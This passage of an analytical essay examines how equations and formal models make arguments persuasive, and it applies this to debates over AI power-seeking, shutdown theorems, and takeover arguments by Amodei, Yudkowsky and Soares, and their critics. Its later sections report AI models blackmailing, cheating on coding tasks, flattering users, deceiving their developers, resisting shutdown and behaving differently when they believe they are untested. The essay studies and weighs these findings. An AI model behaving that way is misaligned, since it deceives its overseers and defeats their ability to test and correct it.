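Nobody seems to have directly replicated Eriksson's experiment, and an attempt to reproduce a related finding failed. Tal and Wansink reported in 2014 that trivial graphs and formulas made claims about a product more persuasive. Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, retested the effect of adding a chart with a total of 623 participants and found that it made the text no more persuasive and sometimes less. This doesn't refute Eriksson, since they tested charts rather than equations, but one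 unreplicated experiment is weak evidence for a general claim about how people respond to mathematics.

### Papers that biologists don't cite

If equations simply impressed people, papers full of them should do well. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, found the opposite. They counted the equations in all 649 papers that three leading journals in ecology and evolution published in 1998, and looked up how often other scientists had cited each paper by 2011. Each additional equation per page in the main text went with 28 percent fewer citations. The effect multiplies, so two additional equations per page leave

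0.72 × 0.72 ≈ 0.52,

or about half the citations. The loss came mostly from papers that were not themselves theoretical, which gave 35 percent fewer citations for each additional equation per page. Theoretical papers showed no such aversion, and they tended to cite long, equation-dense papers more.

Equations in an appendix did not seem to reduce citations, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a loss of a third. Fawcett and Higginson suggested moving some of the mathematics to an appendix, but warned that the main text might then gloss over the assumptions. A reader who skips the appendix may therefore learn the conclusion without the assumptions it depends on.

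The pattern doesn't prove that equations drive readers away. Gibbons (2012) replied that citation data can't separate the density of equations from the amount of theory in a paper, and saw very little evidence that authors could change their citations by adding or removing equations. Chitnis and Smith (2012) argued that readers share the responsibility and should make an effort to understand theory.

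Physicists then argued over whether the pattern holds in their field. Physics World reports that Jonathan Kollmer and colleagues found no sign of it in 1,000 papers from *Physical Review Letters*. Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’*, applied their own statistical method to the same data and found 6 percent fewer citations for each additional equation per page. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2016), in *Reply to comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’*, answered that the data were too noisy to support any such conclusion. Even if the 6 percent figure is right, it is far below the figure for biology, as one would expect if equations deter readers who are less comfortable with mathematics.

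### Admiring a result and using it

Eriksson's participants only had to give a score, which they could do without using the equation. A biologist who wants to build an experiment on a model has to understand it first. Fawcett suggested in a University of Exeter statement that busy scientists, even distinguished physicists, may skip articles that take too much effort to digest. Equations could therefore impress readers who can't check them while discouraging those who would need to check them. This is only a plausible way to reconcile the findings, because no study has followed the same readers from judging a paper to building on it. If it is right, praise for a mathematical result is a poor guide to how many people have checked it.

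Most reviewers of machine-learning papers can read equations but have little time. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018), Zachary Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him early in his doctorate that a paper needed more equations. The colleague didn't approve of the system but thought that even equations that are hard to decipher tend to convince reviewers of a paper's depth. Lipton and Steinhardt borrow the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" for writing that mixes formal and informal claims without making clear how the two are connected.

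*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 8,624 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025 and found that reviewers tended to give higher contribution scores to papers with more equations and tables. This is only a correlation, and papers with more mathematics may simply contribute more.

Scientific training may help readers less with the theorems about AI than it did in Eriksson's experiment. His equation had nothing to do with the abstract, and a person used to equations could see that at a glance. But a theorem about optimal policies is relevant to AI and its proof may be correct, so the reader has to notice that a bridge principle is missing. Skill in algebra doesn't help much with that.

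### Numbers in McNamara's Pentagon

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to calculation mainly when outsiders distrust them. An official whose rivals can attack her judgment needs a rule that seems to leave her no choice. Porter compared French state engineers, whose elite status allowed them a good deal of discretion, with the US Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps developed stricter rules for weighing the costs and benefits of its dams and waterways as railways, power companies and rival agencies challenged its projects.

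Robert McNamara's position in 1961 partly fits this account. He had the president's support and the legal authority to decide, so he was not weak in the way the Corps was. But he had come from running Ford, and he had to overrule generals about weapons that they, not he, might have to use. Systems analysis gave him reasons he could defend in public without claiming military experience. The change was larger for the analysts. A 2008 RAND history describes its staff in the 1950s as advisers with a single client, the Air Force. Those who followed McNamara into government could shape decisions from inside.

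Many officers objected. When McNamara cut the planned B-70 bomber back to a few prototypes, General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, fought for it in Congress. His predecessor, Thomas White, wrote in 1963 that the civilian "defense intellectuals" in Washington alarmed him, and he doubted that they understood the kind of enemy the country faced. Alain Enthoven, who led McNamara's systems analysts, reportedly told one general that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had.

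Enthoven's retort is hard to answer, but it doesn't favour the analysts. If neither man had any experience of nuclear war, neither the general's judgment nor the analyst's numbers deserved special trust on that subject. The officers did know more about fuel, repairs and radios. They also had their own interests to protect, as when they rejected Paxson's turboprops, so the dispute wasn't only about whether to trust experience or calculation.

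The public could also hear an analyst's conclusions in a defense secretary's speech without knowing that the analyst had doubts. Li describes how William Kaufmann, who never believed that the United States would fight a nuclear war, drafted speeches, reports and memos for the defense secretaries and called himself a "ghost-writer".

### What happened to the power-seeking theorems

Citations of a theorem can also omit its conditions. Turner and colleagues stated that their power-seeking theorems concern optimal policies, and that "most reward functions" means most rearrangements of a given function's rewards.

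Joe Carlsmith recommended the work in a talk on existential risk from AI. He summarized it as showing that, for a large class of objectives, a system that optimizes them has a strong reason to reach states that give it many more options. His summary keeps the condition that the system optimizes something, but a listener couldn't tell from it that the large class consists of rearrangements, including many that no designer would choose. Carlsmith also added the word "strong". The theorem is about how often an action is best, not how much better it is. If shutdown is worth 0.90 to an agent and the best alternative is worth 0.91, the agent counts as one that avoids shutdown, though it gains only 0.01 by doing so.

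Carlsmith couldn't list every condition in a short talk, and he encouraged his listeners to look at the work for themselves. But one reader who had spent a long time on it said in an online discussion of the talk that this was very hard, because understanding the theorems meant working through about 20 definitions that build on one another. The reader thought very few people had managed it, although the AI safety community had praised the work highly. The reader also complained that the paper and related posts hadn't properly explained the theorems' limits. According to the reader, the theorems generally don't apply where chance affects the results of actions, may not apply where an agent can return to earlier states, and don't apply at all where it can reverse its move.

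The objection about chance is largely right, since Turner and colleagues left many cases involving chance to future work. The objection about returning to earlier states is too sweeping, because they proved their theorem about average reward partly to deal with loops. But few people could have told which objections were good. Another participant found the complaint plausible because people often criticize economics and biology for overstated mathematics, but admitted to having no real idea of the mathematics in this case. That person had to judge the dispute by its tone and by what usually happens in other fields, as most readers must when they can't follow a theorem.

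Later academic papers mostly made the limits easier to see. Turner and Tadepalli, and then Krakovna and Kramar, listed the limits of their own results, and Thorstad based his objections on what the theorems leave out. So the conditions were less prominent in a summary for a general audience, but specialists discussed them again in later work.

No law or important government policy seems to have been based on the theorems, whereas systems analysis helped McNamara decide what weapons to buy. Any harm from misreading the theorems was mainly to debates about AI risk and, by Turner's own account, to Turner himself, who spent thousands of hours proving them.

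### Confidence without equations

Mathematics can't be the main reason people find the case for AI risk convincing, because much of the public case contains none. Omohundro's chess robot and the familiar machine that turns the world into paperclips are both stories. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on parables and a long fictional account of an AI takeover. Critics say this kind of writing is too loose, and they often complain that nothing could prove the stories wrong. No experiment seems to have tested whether equations make an argument about AI risk more convincing. Eriksson's results suggest that they might for people without scientific training, but a good story might be more convincing still.

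Verbal claims can also spread without anyone checking them. Lipton and Steinhardt compare two well-known papers on training neural networks. One introduced batch normalization and attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift". The paper never defined the term precisely enough for anyone to decide whether the explanation was true, yet a later paper repeated the explanation as "well-known". The other paper introduced the training algorithm Adam and included a theorem about an easier class of problems than the paper mainly addressed. Lipton and Steinhardt think the theorem was perhaps unnecessary, but other researchers could examine the proof, and they found that it was wrong.

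Formal work on strategy and AI has exposed mistakes in the same way. Schelling expected fear of surprise attack to build up in steps, but in the model he wrote down, it didn't. A worked example with a coin toss showed that the sensible-sounding plan of making an agent indifferent to its off switch might lead the agent to arrange its own shutdown. Thornley checked the theorems cited for the plausible claim that a competent AI system must maximize expected utility, and found that they do not prove it.

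An error in a precise statement can be found, but only if someone looks for it. Thornley published his objection 15 years after Omohundro cited the expected utility theorem to support his forecast.

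## The reply that the models are illustrations or proofs of possibility

People who build models of dangerous AI can answer many objections by saying that they never offered a forecast. They can say that Omohundro's chess robot only illustrates an idea, and that a theorem about shutdown proves only that a machine could resist being shut down, so a well-behaved chatbot refutes neither. This reply succeeds only if they really claimed no more than that, and if that is enough to support the conclusions other people draw from their work.

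### Amodei's charge

Amodei, one of the best-known critics of these arguments, also thinks that AI could be catastrophic. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he describes how pessimists apply instrumental convergence to training. They argue that a system trained on a wide variety of tasks learns that power helps with all of them, and eventually seeks it at humanity's expense.

Amodei objects that pessimists mistake a "vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for "definitive proof". He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day misjudge "how easy it is for clean-sounding stories to end up being wrong". He says it is especially hard to predict from first principles how a system will generalize from millions of training environments.

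Amodei also identifies a hidden assumption, that an AI system will be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and will choose whatever means serve it. Anthropic's research has given him a different picture, in which a model first learns from human writing to imitate many kinds of character, with human-like motives. He says researchers believe that later training mostly selects among these characters. Later training can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so the model need not work out for itself that power would help.

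Amodei still calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening", though he denies that catastrophe is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles. Models already behave strangely for many reasons, and he expects some of this behaviour to become more persistent as they grow more capable. A model might copy the rebellious machines of science fiction, decide that humans deserve to die for how they treat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and must defeat the other players. In a footnote he adds that the simple argument contains other doubtful assumptions, and that noticing them should make people less worried about power-seeking in particular and more worried about failures that nobody has foreseen.

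This version is harder to refute than the one he attacks, because it doesn't depend on any single account of what goes wrong. But he calls the probability measurable when nobody has measured it, and he doesn't offer a figure. His examples of the video game and the avenger of animals are also stories, though he supports them with experiments in which models misbehaved for reasons nobody had planned.

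### The complaint about a straw man

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the passage about a single narrow goal a clear straw man. He quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that people talk about a machine that wants only paperclips because it makes the reasoning easier to follow. Yudkowsky thinks a machine that wanted a hundred different things would be just as dangerous.

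A defender of Amodei answered that such a machine would still behave as if it had one goal, because it would spend nearly all its resources on whichever goal loses value most slowly as it is satisfied. Suppose a machine has metal for 1,000 objects. Its first paperclip is worth 5 and each further paperclip is worth half as much as the previous one, while every staple is worth 0.01. The ninth paperclip is worth about 0.02 and the tenth slightly less than 0.01, so the machine makes nine paperclips and 991 staples.

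The example supports Yudkowsky's point that the number of goals hardly matters. But it works only because the machine maximizes, which is the other half of the assumption Amodei called hidden. Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to choose actions by their consequences, at least approximately. He has argued for this openly and at length, so "hidden" is unfair to him, though it may be fair to people who repeat his conclusion without the argument.

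Mowshowitz doesn't think the danger depends even on this. He argues that a system guided by virtues or rules would also see that power is useful, and that psychological complexity should fall away as systems overcome their limitations. In an online discussion of the essay, one reader described a programming agent that could understand the argument for taking over the world without being motivated by it, because training had shaped it to write code rather than to maximize the probability that code gets written. Another reader replied that someone could then build a more powerful system without this restraint. That may be true, but it is a claim about competition between developers, and it needs evidence that the unrestrained system would do better in practice.

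Mowshowitz also endorses a complaint by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the essay considers only modest gains in capability. If systems soon become vastly more capable than people, findings about the personality of today's models may not apply to them. That possibility equally weakens Amodei's evidence for a complex psychology and the use of today's misbehaviour as evidence of danger.

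### Whether anything could count against the book

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a harsher charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three have a stake in the dispute because they founded Mechanize, an AI company that critics accuse of helping to destroy the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training by anything like present methods will produce AI systems with preferences alien to ours, and that these systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues want a theory that also predicts something about earlier systems, and they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it doesn't. They don't demand evidence from an actual hostile superintelligence, which would be unreasonable. In the chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that contains its main argument for misalignment,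 they found a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about a fictional company, and almost no research.

An online appendix to the book lists six kinds of misbehaviour by real models, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery. Yudkowsky and Soares say a theory of alien drives predicts exactly this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the list fits a theory of human drives better. In a point-by-point reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. offers the stranger case of GPT-4o, which adopted a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post about it on Reddit. Neither side said in advance which behaviour would count as alien, so each can claim the same observation as support.

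Barnett and colleagues also point out that millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. S.K. replies that no known model could take over or survive without people, so none would gain by trying. This is a reasonable answer, but if the theory predicts good behaviour from weak systems whatever their motives, years of good behaviour from such systems can't be evidence for or against the theory.

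Barnett and colleagues' most effective example responds to a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares say that many goals could lead a system to pretend to be nice, and that most of those goals would end badly if the system pursued them hard. The example is a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. Many motives could explain the cookies, including a plan to poison everyone, but nobody treats the number of possible motives as a reason to suspect murder. The example points to the same weakness that Belrose and Pope found in counting arguments. The comparison is imperfect because we trust the coworker partly from having met so many people, and nobody has met a superintelligent machine.

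A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reprints some of the book's online material, accused pessimists of treating evidence unevenly. When a system proves hard to steer, the commenter said, they claim their principles predicted it, but when the difficulty turns out to have a different cause that is easy to fix, they don't count this against their principles. Someone could be tempted to treat the shutdown tests this way, because clearer instructions removed so much of the resistance.

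Defenders of the book reply that an argument nobody can test may still be correct, as *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* argues. They also reply that people can test a prediction only against a rival prediction. Those who thought AI would remain a passive tool disagreed with the pessimists about the 2020s, and events have gone against them. But someone who expected capable agents and no catastrophe would have made much the same predictions for the decade as Yudkowsky.

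Some defenders also say that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. A spectator can be sure that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without foreseeing a single move. But she can be sure because grandmasters have beaten beginners in many games, and there is no such record for superintelligent machines. Barnett and colleagues therefore have a good case against near certainty, though they haven't shown that the risk is small.

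Barnett and colleagues' optimism also depends on a bridge principle. They expect developers to make AI safe as engineers made cars and planes safe, by correcting faults in successive versions, and they cite the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every test happens before a system is strong enough to kill us, but the solution has to work afterwards. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between before and after. They say that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and that AI systems will pass through a similar stage in which people can observe problems and correct them.

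That stage would help only if systems behaved the same way in tests as they do elsewhere. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. Another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe it was not being evaluated.

### Three defences of the models

A defender of these models can reply that they are only illustrations, that they prove a risk is possible, or that expected utility theory is the best available theory of agents. Each reply commits the defender to something different.

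Someone who offers the chess robot only as an illustration makes no claim about how often real machines will resist shutdown, so no test can prove her wrong. But authors usually want a model to do more than illustrate. In "Credible Worlds" (2000), the economist Robert Sugden discusses Schelling's model of segregation, which uses two kinds of coin on a chessboard. The player moves any coin that has too few neighbours of its own kind. Even if the threshold is only about a third of a coin's neighbours, the two kinds end up in separate blocks.

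Schelling clearly meant to tell readers something about American cities, although he hadn't shown that people follow this rule when they move house. Sugden argues that readers treat the chessboard as a city that could exist alongside real ones, and infer that the same process may operate in both. They find the inference more convincing when the imagined world fits what they know about causes, much as they judge whether the characters in a novel are believable.

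This describes fairly well how the chess robot persuades people. But readers know about neighbourhoods from living in them, whereas a reader who finds the robot believable may be drawing on what she knows about ambitious people, or on films. As more people work with AI agents, they should get better at judging what is credible, at least for systems like the ones they have used.

The defence from possibility resembles what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. William Dray, who introduced the idea in 1957, imagined a radio listener who hears that a baseball player has caught a ball high up against a 20-foot fence. This seems impossible until the listener learns that the player climbed a ladder to the scorer's platform. The explanation removes the reason for disbelief without showing that such a catch was likely. Dray's listener already knows that the catch happened, but nobody has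 seen an AI system take over the world. Explaining how one could do so therefore removes an objection without showing how likely a takeover is.

The appeal to the best available theory is more ambitious because it defends the bridge principle itself. Yudkowsky relied on it when he offered expected utility as an interim answer to the question of what advanced machines would look like. Supporters of this appeal point to the use of expected utility theory in economics and game theory, and ask critics to name a better theory.

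A critic can doubt expected utility theory without having a better theory. The average weather for a date is the best forecast available a year ahead, but it is still a poor guide to whether it will rain that day. How far to trust expected utility theory depends on its record with agents like the ones in question, and that record is mixed for both people and language models. Amodei's account of learned characters may be a rival for present systems, since it explains some behaviour that a single fixed goal doesn't. However, it is much less precise, and nobody knows whether it will hold for more capable systems.

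### What the authors claimed

The first two defences are available only to authors who kept to illustration or possibility. Several of the best-known texts did not.

| Text | Central claim | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro (2008) | Drives "will appear" unless designers counteract them | Prediction |
| Bostrom (2012) | Many intelligent agents are "likely" to pursue certain means | Prediction |
| Soares and colleagues (2015) | "Toy models" show how particular designs fail | Proof of possibility |
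| Omohundro (2016) | A chess player "should" try to avoid being turned off | Illustration of what would serve a goal |
| Turner and colleagues (2021) | Avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions, and some agents "would generally stop us" from deactivating them | Theorem with a prediction attached |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | An AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours | Prediction |

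In 2008 Omohundro used the chess robot to illustrate a forecast. Calling the story an illustration defends it against criticism but doesn't support the forecast.

Yudkowsky has ruled out reading his work as a claim only about what is possible. He said in *AGI Ruin* that by calling alignment difficult he meant difficult "in practice, using the techniques we actually have". He and Soares also treat toy models as evidence about the world. In *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, part of the online material for their book, they write that the obstacles researchers met in simple models of corrigibility "probably reflect even messier obstacles that would appear in the real world".

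This is a reasonable inference if the real problem contains everything that made the simple one hard. But simplifying a problem can also create new difficulties. Soares and colleagues considered only agents that maximize expected utility, and some of the obstacles they found may come from that restriction, as they suspected.

In a 2014 paper, the Stanford finance professor Paul Pfleiderer called models "chameleons" if their status changes under criticism. Someone draws a conclusion about the real economy from a model with doubtful assumptions. When a critic questions the assumptions, a defender replies that the model is only theoretical and need not be realistic. Afterwards, people go back to citing the conclusion. Pfleiderer proposes checking a model's assumptions against what we already know about the world before applying it.

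None of the texts in the table clearly shows an author doing this. Yudkowsky and Soares stand by their forecast, and Turner later criticised his own theorems publicly. But a community can produce the same effect without anyone being dishonest. One person may cite a power-seeking theorem as a reason to expect AI systems to resist shutdown, while another tells a critic that the theorem was only about optimal policies. Nobody has then defended the step from the theorem to the forecast.

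### What a possibility result adds to a probability

Suppose a reader gives a 5 percent probability to the hypothesis that advanced AI systems will dangerously resist correction. A researcher then publishes a model in which an agent does so. How far the reader should change her mind depends on how much likelier this result was if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If it was twice as likely, the odds go from 5 to 95 to 10 to 95, and the new probability is

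10 / (10 + 95) ≈ 9.5 percent.

If 50 of 1,000 such hypotheses are true, and researchers would find a supporting result for 80 percent of the true ones and 40 percent of the false ones, they find 40 + 380 = 420 results. Of those 420 hypotheses, 40 are true, which is 9.5 percent, as before. Only 10 of the 580 hypotheses for which they search and find nothing are true, so a failed search should lower the reader's estimate from 5 percent to about 1.7 percent. She can raise her estimate when researchers find a result only if she would have lowered it had they found none.

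If a modeller could have produced the result either way, the estimate stays at 5 percent. Pfleiderer warned of this as "theoretical cherry-picking", in which a modeller with enough freedom chooses the assumptions that produce the conclusion he wants. AI researchers have a good deal of this freedom, and have built some model agents that deceive their programmers to avoid shutdown, some that wait for permission and some that arrange their own shutdown. The existence of any one of these models is therefore weak evidence about actual systems. A result is stronger evidence when the modeller had independent reasons for the assumptions and might not have got the result he was looking for, as happened to Schelling when he tried to model a spiral of fear.

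A proof that shows only that an outcome is possible can still matter to a reader who doubted that the outcome made sense. Suppose she thought there was a 50 percent chance that the scenario was incoherent, and a 10 percent chance that it would happen if it was coherent. Her overall estimate was then 5 percent. A consistent model removes the first doubt, so her estimate rises to 10 percent. A second proof of coherence would not raise it further, and even the first would not change the estimate of a reader who never doubted that the scenario was coherent.

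Readers can also easily count the same support several times. Four independent results, each twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, would raise its probability from 5 percent to about 46 percent. But many of the theorems about power and shutdown assume that the agent maximizes expected utility or reward. If real systems don't even approximately do that, those theorems all lose much of their relevance together, so four of them are much weaker evidence than four independent findings.

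### What possibility can justify

A small probability is often enough to justify looking for a problem. Suppose a company could spend $2 million to test a new model for a fault that would do $10 billion of damage. If the chance of the fault is one in a thousand and the test would catch it half the time, the test saves, on average,

0.001 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $5 million,

so it is worth running. Scrapping the model at a cost of $5 billion would be worthwhile only if the chance of the fault were above 50 percent. At one in a million, even the test would cost more than it saved. A proof that the fault is possible can't tell the company which of these cases it is in, but it can tell the company what to test for.

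Experiments can show that a behaviour is possible in a real system. Amodei describes one in which Claude was given training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and then deceived and undermined the company's employees. Some critics call such experiments entrapment, because the set-up practically implies the bad behaviour. He replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognise only in retrospect. This is a good reason to monitor models in ordinary use, but it doesn't show how common the traps are. Monitoring would help to find that out.

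Amodei's proposals for government follow the same reasoning. He supports laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large AI developers to disclose their safety practices and exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He wants limited rules while researchers look for evidence that would justify stronger ones, and says this research must also be able to find evidence that the danger is absent. He is wary of detailed rules partly because Anthropic's voluntary policy drew lines that later looked silly.

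Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that this approach reverses the burden of proof, since a company ought to show that its project won't destroy the world. He says Amodei wants definitive proof of danger before changing course, but Amodei asks only for stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger than exists today. Stewart still has reason to worry about waiting for that evidence, because Amodei accepts that some faults in training may become evident only when it is too late.

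*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argues that people can conclude that building superintelligence now is reckless without being as confident as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. This is correct, since a 5 percent chance of disaster would persuade many people to stop if everyone's life were at stake. But even a 5 percent estimate is a claim about likelihood, and it needs evidence about how developers train systems, what those systems come to want and whether people could correct them.

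Showing that a disaster is possible can't replace that evidence, because disasters are possible whether or not AI development stops. If a careful company stops work, a careless one might take its place, or a pandemic might occur that an AI system would have prevented. Someone who would halt AI development because of one possible disaster, while disregarding these others, has already judged that disaster to be more likely or worse than the others.
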